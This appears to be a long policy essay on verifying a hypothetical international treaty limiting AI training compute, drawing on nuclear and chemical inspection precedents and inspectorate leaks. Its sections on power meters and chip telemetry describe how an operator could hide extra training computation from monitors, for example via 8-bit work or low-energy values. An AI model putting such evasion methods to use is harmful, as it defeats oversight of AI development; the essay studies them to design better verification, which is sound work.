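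Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. In the last phase, submarines built in Australia would use complete, welded power units. Before any fuel enters a paragraph 14 arrangement, the IAEA must receive advance notice of the transfer, including what the material is and its expected quantity and composition. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report on Australia, describes negotiations over further reporting and verification before the fuel enters the arrangement, and over when ordinary safeguards would resume, all "while protecting classified information".

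Much of the Australian programme is open to inspectors. Australia has given the IAEA early designs for its planned facilities and its nuclear plans for the coming years. Inspectors have visited the future construction site and a naval base, and have taken environmental samples. Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna has told the IAEA's Board that, under the AUKUS agreement, Britain and the United States cannot transfer nuclear material until the arrangement is in place. The IAEA therefore has some leverage, although paragraph 14 gives it no say over the military activity itself.

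Brazil is designing its own reactor and making its own fuel from low-enriched uranium, so it has more technology to hide. Its safeguards agreement provides for "special procedures" while the fuel is in naval use. In a working paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, Brazil (2022) said these procedures would let the IAEA check that no material had gone missing while protecting "sensitive technological and operational parameters". The Brazilian-Argentine nuclear accounting agency would record the total quantity and composition of the fuel. Spent fuel would return to ordinary safeguards when it went into long-term dry storage.

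A second IAEA report, *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), describes how the talks with Brazil have worked. Brazil made its proposal in May 2022 and told the IAEA which technology and information it considered classified. The IAEA replied with measures that took those secrets into account, including possible ways to protect information about the fuel. By September 2024 the two sides had tested a procedure for checking the design of a land-based prototype reactor during construction without revealing sensitive details. An AI treaty body could negotiate in the same order. The ministry would first say what it wanted to protect, and the inspectors would then propose checks that avoided it.

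South Korea gave formal notice in September 2026 that it wanted to begin talks, and held its first technical consultation with the IAEA on 8 October. It plans to make the fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. The talks will continue throughout 2027.

Inspectors can't reach a submarine at sea, so the IAEA wants to check the fuel before and after a voyage. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that inspectors needed a technical way to confirm that the material loaded at departure was still there when the submarine returned to port (fnnews, 2026). Such a method would let the navy keep the route and the reactor's operation secret.

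### China's objections

China objects both to the submarines and to the way the IAEA is making these arrangements. At the Board meeting on 18 November 2026, China's ambassador, Li Song, said that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korean submarine fuel, rather than leave this to technical talks between Seoul and the IAEA. He described the South Korean project as the second, after AUKUS, to involve a transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes. The United States replied that the IAEA already has authority to negotiate such arrangements, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

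The AUKUS governments had made a broader case a year earlier in *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement published by the Australian mission in Vienna. They argued that every state may negotiate its safeguards directly and confidentially with the IAEA, and that a single model would not suit programmes that differ so much. In *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the British Foreign Office (FCDO) rejected suggestions that the Board would be bypassed, because the finished Australian arrangement will go to the Board for "appropriate action".

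That phrase does not settle whether the Board must approve the text or only take note of it. China's procedural point has some force, even though China has a political interest in obstructing its rivals' submarines and, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, runs its own without any such arrangement. Rauf, writing for InDepthNews, expects the Australian and Brazilian arrangements to set precedents for every later applicant. Under an AI treaty, a state would need to know the terms of a rival's exclusion even if it had no right to know what the rival was training. If the rival agreed those terms privately with the treaty body, other members would not know how much computation the exclusion covered.

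Talks on Australia's arrangement were still continuing in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), another statement from the Australian mission. Five years after the AUKUS announcement, nobody outside the negotiations knows exactly what a paragraph 14 arrangement will contain, so the clause is a weaker precedent than its age suggests.

### Declaring only totals

A state could also declare national totals, such as the number of chips it uses for all its classified work and the FLOP they perform in a year. Paragraph 14 similarly requires a state to report the total quantity of unsafeguarded material.

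Someone in the government has to add up the figures. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, explain that under the Chemical Weapons Convention a state must combine the information from all its facilities, and that uniform formats make this much simpler. For classified AI work, the office combining the figures would need access to every compartment, or it would have to accept numbers from agencies whose records it could not see.

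The value of a total depends mostly on its size. The ministry's run takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and its 512 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^24 in a year at half speed. Suppose the state reports training separately from the use of finished models, all its runs begin and end within the year, and the figures are honest:

| Total for classified training | Runs that could produce it | What the treaty body could conclude |
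|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^22 FLOP | Any number of small runs | No run broke either limit |
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP | The ministry's run, or an illegal modification of a downloaded model | No run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but one may have broken the post-training limit of 10^23 |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP | About sixteen runs like the ministry's, about eight of twice the size, or one at eight times the limit | Almost nothing about any single run |

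Annual reporting creates a loophole at the end of the year. If the ministry began its illegal 46-day run in early December, about half the computation would fall in each year, and both totals could stay below the limit. A rolling twelve-month total would include the whole run and exceed the limit.

A total that combined training with the use of finished models would be easier to abuse, because the ministry could pass off the second half of its illegal run as 12.6 trillion tokens processed by a finished model. An intelligence agency that sorts intercepted messages by computer might claim such a workload, and nobody outside the agency could check the claim.

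Totals don't always protect secrets well, either. If the ministry's run is the country's only classified one, the total is the same FLOP figure that an ordinary declaration would give, and a rise from zero reveals that a project has begun. A country with fifty secret projects can hide each of them in its total, but that total will probably be far above 10^24 FLOP, so it won't show that any particular project obeyed the limit.

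A treaty could avoid this problem by capping the total a state can exempt. The IAEA's 1968 safeguards system, also reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, let a state exempt, on request, up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium at a time, with the uranium counted at less than its full weight. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it could ignore what happened to the exempted kilogram. The equivalent for AI would be about 64 H100s, which at half speed would need a year to reach 10^24 FLOP. The ministry has eight times as many. A cap low enough to make violations impractical would therefore be too low to exempt the sort of run that armed forces would want to keep secret.

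### Where the excluded category ends

Critics of an exclusion can object that outsiders cannot tell what belongs in it. Submarine fuel is easier to check, because inspectors can weigh it before and after use. Counting the chips that enter and leave a classified programme would not reveal how much training they had done.

Even with uranium, a state can use the label for material that other states suspect is meant for something else. Iran now says it needs its enriched uranium, including stocks at 60 per cent, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms at that level before the attacks of June 2025. Inspectors could not tell from the enrichment level alone whether the material was meant for naval fuel, because some navies use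 weapons-grade fuel and others use low-enriched uranium. They would have to judge what Iran intended to do with it.

With AI, a government could move a run into the excluded category by signing a contract. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s agrees to build a military version of its next model, and the government classifies the work. The run could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours, and the company would not have to declare it. The treaty could limit the exclusion to computers that the armed forces own, but a government can buy or requisition a data centre. The treaty could instead list the excluded sites, but then the state would have to reveal the locations it most wanted to hide.

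The treaty body might estimate by subtraction how many chips are in classified use. If chip makers' records show that a country received a million H100s and the civilian register accounts for 990,000, up to 10,000 could be in classified use. But a one per cent error in the records would produce the same gap, and 10,000 chips running at half speed would reach the limit in a little over two days.

A rule for models that leave the classified category would be more practical. Under paragraph 14, safeguards apply to uranium again when it returns to peaceful use. An AI treaty could similarly require a state to declare a model, with its training history, before passing it to a company or another government. This would stop states from using the exclusion to produce illegal civilian models, but it would not cover a model that the ministry kept for itself.

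A complete exclusion makes a violation harder to prove, although supporters are right that a state determined to cheat would hide its run under any of the other arrangements too. If every run above the reporting threshold must be declared, evidence of an undeclared run is evidence of a violation. If classified runs are excluded, the government can answer that the work is classified, and its accusers must then prove that the run exceeded 10^24 FLOP without seeing any of the records.

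Rivals could test a declared total of the chips a state uses for classified work. If a rival learned of more chips than the state had declared, the state would have to explain the difference, even though it had never described any individual run.

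## How little can a declaration say and still be checked?

The dispute over who should hold a declaration is partly about what it contains, which could range from the full file to just a national total. If inspectors could check a run from a few harmless numbers, the ministry would lose little by sending those numbers to a rival, and officials would have a weaker case for excluding classified runs. Sharing becomes much harder to defend if a credible check needs the training code and data.

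### Chips and dates

Suppose the ministry moves its run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP to a larger cluster of a thousand H100s, and declares only the number of chips and the dates. Each chip can perform at most 990 × 10^12 operations a second in 16-bit format. Training never reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called its utilisation. At 40 per cent, the ministry needs about 14.7 days:

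5.04 × 10^23 ÷ (1,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.27 × 10^6 seconds

An inspector has to work in the other direction, from the chips and dates to the computation, and several answers fit:

| Number format | Utilisation | Computation in 14.7 days | Within the limit of 10^24 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40% | 5.0 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 16-bit | 100% | 1.26 × 10^24 | No |
| 8-bit | 40% | 1.01 × 10^24 | No, by less than 1% |
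| 8-bit | 100% | 2.5 × 10^24 | No |

An 8-bit format stores each number less precisely than a 16-bit one, but an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second in it. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts total operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using lower precision doesn't reduce the count. By switching to 8-bit, the ministry could therefore train on 8.4 trillion tokens instead of 4.2 trillion, and break the limit, with the same chips and dates.

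The inspector needs to know the number format because 8-bit training is a practical worry, unlike full utilisation, which is only a theoretical one. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in an 8-bit format, and the MIRI commentary calls 50 per cent utilisation in 8-bit "realistic but optimistic". If the run was in 16-bit, she doesn't need the exact utilisation, because the run stays legal at anything below about 79 per cent. She only has to be confident that nobody could have exceeded that figure.

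Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ran plain matrix multiplications on a single Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, and reached 79 per cent of its published 16-bit peak. A thousand chips that have to exchange results during training should do considerably worse. However, Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem, so a treaty could not yet set a ceiling on utilisation with much confidence.

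For small enough runs, a declaration needs to give only the chip count and dates. Even running in 8-bit at full speed, a thousand H100s would take 5.8 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an inspector who trusted the declared count and dates could approve any shorter run without knowing more. At the ministry's actual speed, this would cover runs of up to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Newer chips with 4-bit formats would lower that limit.

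A treaty could also restrict the chips instead of requiring more information about the run. Article VII of the MIRI draft lets the treaty body restrict the rate and numerical precision at which chips operate, mainly to distinguish permitted uses from prohibited ones. If the treaty body disabled the 8-bit format and capped the chips at three-quarters of their 16-bit peak, the ministry's cluster could not reach the limit in 14.7 days. These restrictions would not slow the ministry's run, which uses only 40 per cent of that peak. But they would have to withstand tampering by a state that owned the chips.

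### What each further field gives away

The number format would tell a rival something about the ministry's training method. Training in 8-bit is harder to keep stable, so a ministry that declares an 8-bit run shows that its engineers have solved that problem. Utilisation shows how good the ministry's software and the connections between its chips are. A rival could also multiply utilisation by the chip count, the peak rate per chip and the training time to get the run's FLOP, even if the ministry left that field blank.

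An inspector may also want to know whether the chips were training at all, since the ministry could claim that they had only been running a finished model. A power meter can help because chips in training draw high power while they process a batch of data and less while they exchange corrections to the parameters, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this cycle as its timing drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that made no attempt to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

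They also tried eight ways of hiding a training run. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs over a day of observation. In small experiments, varying the work made training need 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. However, the simulated data came from a model of a data centre's power use, not from a real data centre. The method also works by detecting a regular cycle, so other software with a similar cycle could trigger it.

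The rhythm depends on the model's size, the batch size, the hardware and how the operator divides the work among the chips. Suppose a rival knows that the ministry's cluster performs 4 × 10^17 operations a second, and sees from the meter that each step takes one second. At six operations per parameter per token, the number of parameters times the number of tokens in a batch must be about 6.6 × 10^16. If the rival guesses a batch of four million tokens, the size Meta used for Llama 2, it gets 16.5 billion parameters. That is closer to the correct number, 20 billion, than the roughly 65 billion it would have guessed from the FLOP figure alone.

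Finer measurements may also reveal the model's internal structure. *Energon* (2025) describes software trained to recognise language models from traces of a chip's power use and temperature. It identified the number of attention heads, the parallel units a model uses to relate words to one another, with 100 per cent accuracy on the test sets. It also told four families of models apart with an average accuracy of 89 per cent. However, the software had been trained on traces of the same models, and a rival would not have such traces for a secret military model.

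### Harmless declarations combined

Suppose the ministry also trains a weather model on its cluster and sees no reason to keep that run secret. It declares a thousand chips, 14 hours and 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A rival can calculate from these figures that the cluster runs at about 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit. For the classified run, the ministry declares only the number of chips and the 14.7 days. The rival applies the utilisation from the weather model and gets 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure the ministry had withheld.

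A series of declarations also reveals when a country trains its models. If the ministry's classified runs begin in January, July, October and December, its development cycle is getting shorter. If a run starts again on the same chips a week later, the first attempt probably failed. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that aggregate reports can reveal how often a laboratory experiments, and that patterns of chip outages can reveal the reliability of a country's computing base. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, hiring and scientific publications to estimate how quickly the country could mobilise its computers.

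The ministry cannot know how much a rival could later infer, because the rival can store today's declarations and analyse them with better software in five years. Daley expects governments to assume the worst and restrict what they provide. That leaves more doubt about compliance, and other governments then demand more access. He argues that a technically better monitor can therefore make an agreement less likely, if it improves spying as much as verification.

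States could break some of these links. The ministry could round its dates to the nearest month, or the treaty body could keep the reports on civilian runs away from anyone who reads the classified ones. But rounding to a month would defeat the chips-and-dates check, because the inspector could no longer tell 14.7 days from 30. She would need the exact dates, even if other governments saw only the month.

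### Tonnes, grams and code

| | Chemical declaration | Nuclear declaration | AI declaration under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Tonnes of each chemical, sites, activities | Grams of material, its composition, the design of the plant | Training code, training data, FLOP estimate, with a separate register of chips |
| What a thief gains | Possible targets and some commercial information | The location of material and some knowledge of plant design | The means to repeat the run, and data that is useful without any training |
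| What the thief still lacks | The chemicals and the equipment to make them | The uranium or plutonium | Chips, for a few weeks |

Under the CWC, governments declare a plant's production of the large-volume industrial chemicals in the third schedule only in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The ministry could similarly declare a run "between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP". Other governments would learn that it claimed to have obeyed the limit, but little about the model. The band would not reduce what inspectors need, because they would still have to tell a run just below the top of the band from one just above it.

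Nuclear accounts are much more precise, but a spy who steals an account of 50 kilograms of uranium doesn't get the uranium. Someone who stole the ministry's code and data could read the intelligence reports in the data straight away. They could also repeat the run, which takes about 350,000 chip-hours and would cost roughly $700,000 at two dollars an hour. If the thief's country belonged to the treaty, it would have to declare the new run or hide it.

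Nuclear safeguards have worked without the IAEA ever asking a country for its weapon designs, which, like software, are files that anyone can copy. The IAEA counts nuclear material instead, because nobody can build a bomb without several kilograms of it, whatever the design. An AI treaty could count chip-time for the same reason, without asking for code. AI declarations therefore need not be more dangerous than chemical ones, even though software, unlike chemicals, can be copied.

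Chip-time is a looser measure than weight, though, and the same chips may do commercial, scientific and intelligence work. Daley, drawing on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Inspectors have to ask more about what happens inside a facility when its permitted and prohibited uses are harder to tell apart from outside.

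### What researchers consider the minimum

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. The proposals differ more on how to oversee the work the chips do. Five call for reports on computing use, four would require an authority's approval before training, and only three would have someone re-run declared workloads. The comparison records which measures each proposal contains, not whether its authors consider them indispensable, but it suggests that the dispute is mostly over the contents of a run.

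A year before the MIRI draft, the same researchers described a lighter method for a different treaty in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). A data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done, inspectors would check parts of it, and the operator would then show that too few chip-hours remained for a violation. They also proposed limiting the connections between groups of chips, which inspectors would check by examining the cables, without needing to see the code. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast links inside it but only one slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text answers but too slow for training across several groups.

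That would allow a very short declaration for a cluster that only runs finished models, but it would not suit the ministry, which needs fast links to train. It also fits the MIRI limits badly, because 128 H100s with no outside connection, running at 40 per cent utilisation, could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two days and the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in under eight months.

The 2025 draft requires all the code and data partly because it also has to enforce its list of approved techniques, and chip-hours don't show which techniques a ministry used. A treaty that limited only FLOP would have much less reason to require code. Negotiators who want a short declaration might therefore have to give up the list and accept that a ministry could use better methods to train a more capable model with a legal amount of computation.

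Baker and colleagues want inspectors to be able to identify the models, data and code behind large-scale work, because a treaty might limit any of them. But a trusted machine could identify these instead of a person, as in a partial re-run, so a short declaration could still be checked thoroughly.

Other approaches use measurements that don't require access to the code. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their software detected training with 98 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. The readings also come from chips that the ministry controls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes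 a gateway, trusted by both sides, that would record a cluster's network traffic as raw evidence for later checks. The ministry could then declare very little at first, but it would have to accept a device recording its traffic.

### How much computation a power meter can miss

A power meter outside the chips is harder for the ministry to falsify, but it measures energy, not operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy per operation can vary. On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values the chip was multiplying. Zeros take less energy because fewer transistors switch. A cheat could run the declared work on low-energy values and use the saved energy for hidden work in 8-bit format. The meter would show the same total as an honest run on high-energy values.

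The researchers express hidden work as a percentage of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. In their tests, cheating runs hid up to 41 per cent without using more energy than an honest run might. Their calculated upper bound was 116 per cent, which can exceed 100 because 8-bit work runs faster than work in the declared format. Both figures assume that the inspector has already confirmed that format. The bound is highest when the declared work uses 42 per cent of the machine, close to the 40 per cent that the ministry's run uses.

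The ministry declared 5 × 10^23 FLOP for its run. To reach the limit, it would need to use another 39 per cent of the cluster's full 16-bit capacity over the 14.7 days. If the A100 results carried over to a thousand H100s, which nobody has shown, an attack that hid 41 per cent would conceal just enough computation to exceed the limit.

Re-running the declared work on trusted hardware would lower the upper bound to 34 per cent, which would clear the ministry. But whoever does the re-run needs the actual values that the chips multiplied, which come from the model and the training data. The inspector would also have to know the chips' clock speed. Without it, the bound stays at about 100 per cent, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for reading it. They reach 5.9 per cent only by also assuming that the hidden work resembles one of two transformer workloads they measured,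 and that the chip was already warm.

Even 5.9 per cent would not be enough for every run. If the ministry declared 9 × 10^23 FLOP on the same chips at the same utilisation, it would need to hide only 4 per cent of capacity to cross the limit. A treaty could therefore require more information as runs approach the limit: chips and dates for the smallest runs, number format and power records for those in the middle, and supervised re-runs for those near the limit. A ministry that wanted to protect its data could train a smaller model.

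### A trial with two teams

Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and describe extending this to a whole facility as an open question. An operator with a thousand chips can choose how to spread the declared work among them, and a meter on the building also records the power used for cooling.

A trial on a real cluster could settle much of this. An operating team would train a model on a thousand H100s and file a declaration, which would be honest in some runs and in others would hide extra computation as well as the team could manage. Inspectors would start with the chips and dates, then receive the number format, the power record, the clock speed and finally the results of partial re-runs. They would give a verdict at each stage. Each run could last a day or two, because the share of computation that is hidden matters more than the total.

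A second team would play the rival. It would receive the same fields at the same stages, along with the declarations from earlier runs, and try to work out the number of parameters and tokens, the training method and the date of the next run. Daley recommends joint tests that measure both what a system detects and what it leaks, including when someone queries it repeatedly or combines it with other data. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that it doesn't show that a whole treaty could resist a hostile state. As a precedent, he points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban, though he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

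Governments would still have to decide how many errors they could accept. In 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven, and Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. But the trial would have a clear target for the ministry's run: detecting hidden work above 39 per cent of capacity. If inspectors could detect it from the chips, dates, number format, clock speed and power record, while the rival team's estimates of the model remained poor, the code and data could stay out of the declaration. If inspectors succeeded only after re-running parts of the training, a machine that both sides trusted would have to read the code and data.

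## Have international inspectorates kept secrets?

Even a short declaration would contain facts that a rival wants, and a supervised re-run would bring inspectors or their machines close to the code and data. The defence ministry can judge the risk partly by how well earlier inspectorates protected what they learned. The IAEA and the OPCW have both lost confidential material. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched for Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s, was accused of becoming a cover for American spying. The culprits in these cases range from hackers to member governments, and a precaution that stops one may not stop another.

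### Break-ins from outside

On 25 November 2012, a previously unknown group called Parastoo posted the contact details of more than 100 experts who worked with the IAEA. Two days later the agency acknowledged that someone had hacked one of its servers, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). The group wanted the experts to sign a petition to investigate Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, and vaguely threatened those who didn't. An IAEA spokesperson quoted in DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) said the data came from an old server that the agency had shut down some time before. Nobody had wiped the server, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012).

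The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said he did not believe the thieves had taken any safeguards information. Within hours the group claimed to have access to a newer server too, and posted what it called confidential documents, letters and satellite images, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. The agency declined to comment. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, saw nothing obviously confidential in the images. Another specialist, Jeffrey Lewis, thought the files concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The confirmed loss is therefore a list of contact addresses, which would still be useful to anyone planning a more serious intrusion.

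Russian military intelligence, the GRU, made a more serious attempt to hack the OPCW in April 2018. Four officers flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports, hired a car and parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot held equipment for breaking into wifi networks, and an antenna lay under a jacket on the rear shelf. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, interrupted them on 13 April while the equipment was running, and escorted them out of the country. The Dutch defence ministry waited until October to publish this account, which appears in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018).

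American prosecutors charged the four men and three other GRU officers on the same day. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes how the unit allegedly worked. Officers in Russia researched their targets, registered look-alike web domains and sent emails designed to capture passwords. If that failed, or if the stolen accounts did not open the right files, a team travelled to the target and broke in through a nearby wifi network. In Lausanne in 2016, officers allegedly used a hotel's wifi to reach the laptop of an official from a Canadian anti-doping organisation, then used the official's password to enter the organisation's network in Canada. Data on a device the Dutch seized linked it to that hotel. The four officers had planned to travel on from The Hague to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory was analysing chemical samples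 for the OPCW, which was then investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England.

Russia rejected the charges. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called the visit a "routine trip" and a misunderstanding, according to DW. The seized equipment makes that hard to believe, although no court has tried the officers. Expelling them did not end the campaign. *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports a British finding that GRU officers posed as Swiss federal authorities in emails to OPCW officials in May, a month after the arrests. In a statement, the OPCW (2018) said it had noticed more cyber activity since early that year and had taken measures against it, but did not say whether any attempt had succeeded.

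The host country's intelligence service stopped the GRU team in The Hague. A treaty body can have its own guards and software, but it still depends on its host to detect spies outside its premises. Choosing a host city for an AI treaty body is therefore a security decision. A host with a strong intelligence service offers better protection, but it also has the best opportunity to spy on the treaty body. Laboratories and contractors need the same protection, because the GRU was willing to look for the OPCW's results in Switzerland.

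### How AI changes the odds

AI systems can now do or speed up much of the work described in the American indictment. In 2026 capable systems can research an organisation's staff, write convincing messages in their languages, search software for flaws, and carry out long sequences of steps inside a network with little human help. The GRU needed officers to do this in 2018. A group with the modest skills that Parastoo showed in 2012 could now attempt something closer to a military operation, and an intelligence service could run the same campaign against all of an organisation's staff at once.

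A small organisation will find it hard to keep up with attackers who use AI. The OPCW employs about 500 people, most of them inspectors, analysts and administrators. Its defenders can also use AI to search for weaknesses, but they must fix each one without interrupting inspections, and an attacker needs only one that they have missed. Old equipment seems to make this worse, judging by the server that nobody wiped in 2012. AI also makes stolen archives more valuable, because it can help a thief make sense of thousands of training logs that would once have required a team of engineers.

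Some old precautions still work. A treaty body could keep declarations on an isolated network in a guarded room. An AI system can't email a computer that has no outside connection, so someone would have to bribe an employee or carry a device in to get at them. This is much harder to maintain if the treaty body has to send files to governments, because each government then needs an isolated network too.

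The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of organisations that hold the declarations. Suppose, using an invented rate, that each holder has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of an intrusion in which the archive is stolen. With a single custodian, the yearly risk is 2 per cent. If a treaty body and 49 governments each hold a copy, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. If AI tools triple the risk for each holder to 6 per cent, the chance of a theft somewhere among the fifty rises to about 95 per cent. At that higher rate, the chance with three holders, roughly what the MIRI draft provides for, is about 17 per cent. Real rates would differ between Washington and a small ministry, but that difference would mostly help attackers, who can choose the weakest holder.

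### Inspectors who disagreed

The OPCW's best-known leak came from inside the organization and concerned its investigation in Douma, near Damascus. Dozens of people died there in April 2018 in what the OPCW later concluded was a chemical attack. Its Fact-Finding Mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to assign blame, but another OPCW team attributed the attack to the Syrian air force in 2023.

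In May 2019 a group of academics critical of the official account published a 15-page engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson judged that two gas cylinders found at the scene had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would point to a staged attack. Three independent engineering studies commissioned by the mission contradict him, according to Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020). In October a second former inspector, Brendan Whelan, presented his own criticisms to an invited panel in Brussels under the pseudonym "Alex". WikiLeaks published ten internal documents over the following weeks.

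The Director-General had already ordered an inquiry under the OPCW's procedure for suspected breaches. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people and examined emails and computers. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two men Inspectors A and B. It found that Inspector A had approached engineering companies without permission. When his team leader told him to stop contacting outsiders, he recruited university professors and misled them into thinking the OPCW had engaged them. He gave them a USB stick that he said contained only public material. A forensic examination found documents and images on it classified Highly Protected, the OPCW's top level. He also sent the professors drafts from a personal Gmail account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know about it.

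According to the report, Inspector B continued to discuss Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after he left in August 2018. The investigators called both men's breaches deliberate and serious, but could not establish who sent the assessment to the website. Both men had declined to give evidence. In response, the OPCW announced that it would require training, have each employee declare every year that they understood the rules, and review its confidentiality policy against those of six other organisations.

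The inspectors describe the events very differently. In a statement summarised in a United Nations document (2020), Henderson said that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had taken place. He denied being a whistleblower and wanted scientists and engineers to settle the question. Whelan (2026) says the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He wrote to the Director-General in March 2019, offering to travel to the Netherlands for a meeting. The reply in June reminded him of his secrecy agreement. When he emailed two former colleagues about his concerns, an official passed on the Director-General's instruction "to not engage with this person". The OPCW later barred him from working there again.

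Whelan challenged that decision before the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The tribunal ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him 20,000 euros of the 350,000 he had initially sought. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which is highly critical of Whelan, points out that the judges did not consider whether his claims about Douma were true. Whelan sees the case as vindication because, he says, the OPCW's own submissions confirmed that it had withheld evidence and sidelined inspectors. The ruling undermines the OPCW's disciplinary procedure, but it doesn't show that the inspectors were right about the attack. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 1* (2020) found Whelan's claims about the chemistry flawed and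 overstated. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports that other independent experts who read the leaked papers reached a similar view.

Governments used the leaks to attack the findings. Russia invited Henderson to give his account at an informal meeting of Security Council members, and Syria sent the OPCW a list of questions about the inquiry, which it wanted published on the OPCW's website (Syrian Mission to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020). Al-Bab suggests that Russia had seen Henderson's assessment before the public did, because a Russian letter of 26 April 2019 made very similar points about the cylinders. The similarity is suggestive at most, since Russian engineers could have studied the same photographs.

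An AI treaty body would face the same danger. Its reviewers would disagree over whether a run had stayed under the limit, and some would be convinced that their superiors had approved a dangerous model for political reasons. Higher pay and heavier penalties would do little to stop a reviewer from leaking if she believed that many lives were at stake. Al-Bab notes that the OPCW's secrecy also made the accusations harder to answer, because the mission did not identify its witnesses or outside experts. A reviewer who disagrees needs someone who has access to the same file and is obliged to hear her, such as a standing panel of cleared scientists from several countries. The panel could record her dissent without publishing the ministry's data. Some reviewers would still be dissatisfied, but they could no longer claim that leaking was the only way to be heard.

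### From government to newspaper

The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran reach journalists so regularly that diplomats treat it as normal. On 2 December 2020, Iran told the agency that it planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. The agency reported this to member states, and Reuters had the report by 4 December. Iran's ambassador complained that it had appeared in the media before members of the Board of Governors could find it, according to *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. His Russian counterpart complained of "yet another" leak and asked whether stricter rules would help.

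Nobody has publicly identified the source, and the agency can hardly find it among everyone with access to GovAtom, its website for governments. A government that leaks such a report usually wants to influence a debate, and it can do so without admitting to the leak. An AI treaty body could vary the wording slightly in each government's copy so that it could trace a published quotation to the government that received it, but this would not catch a diplomat who described the contents in conversation.

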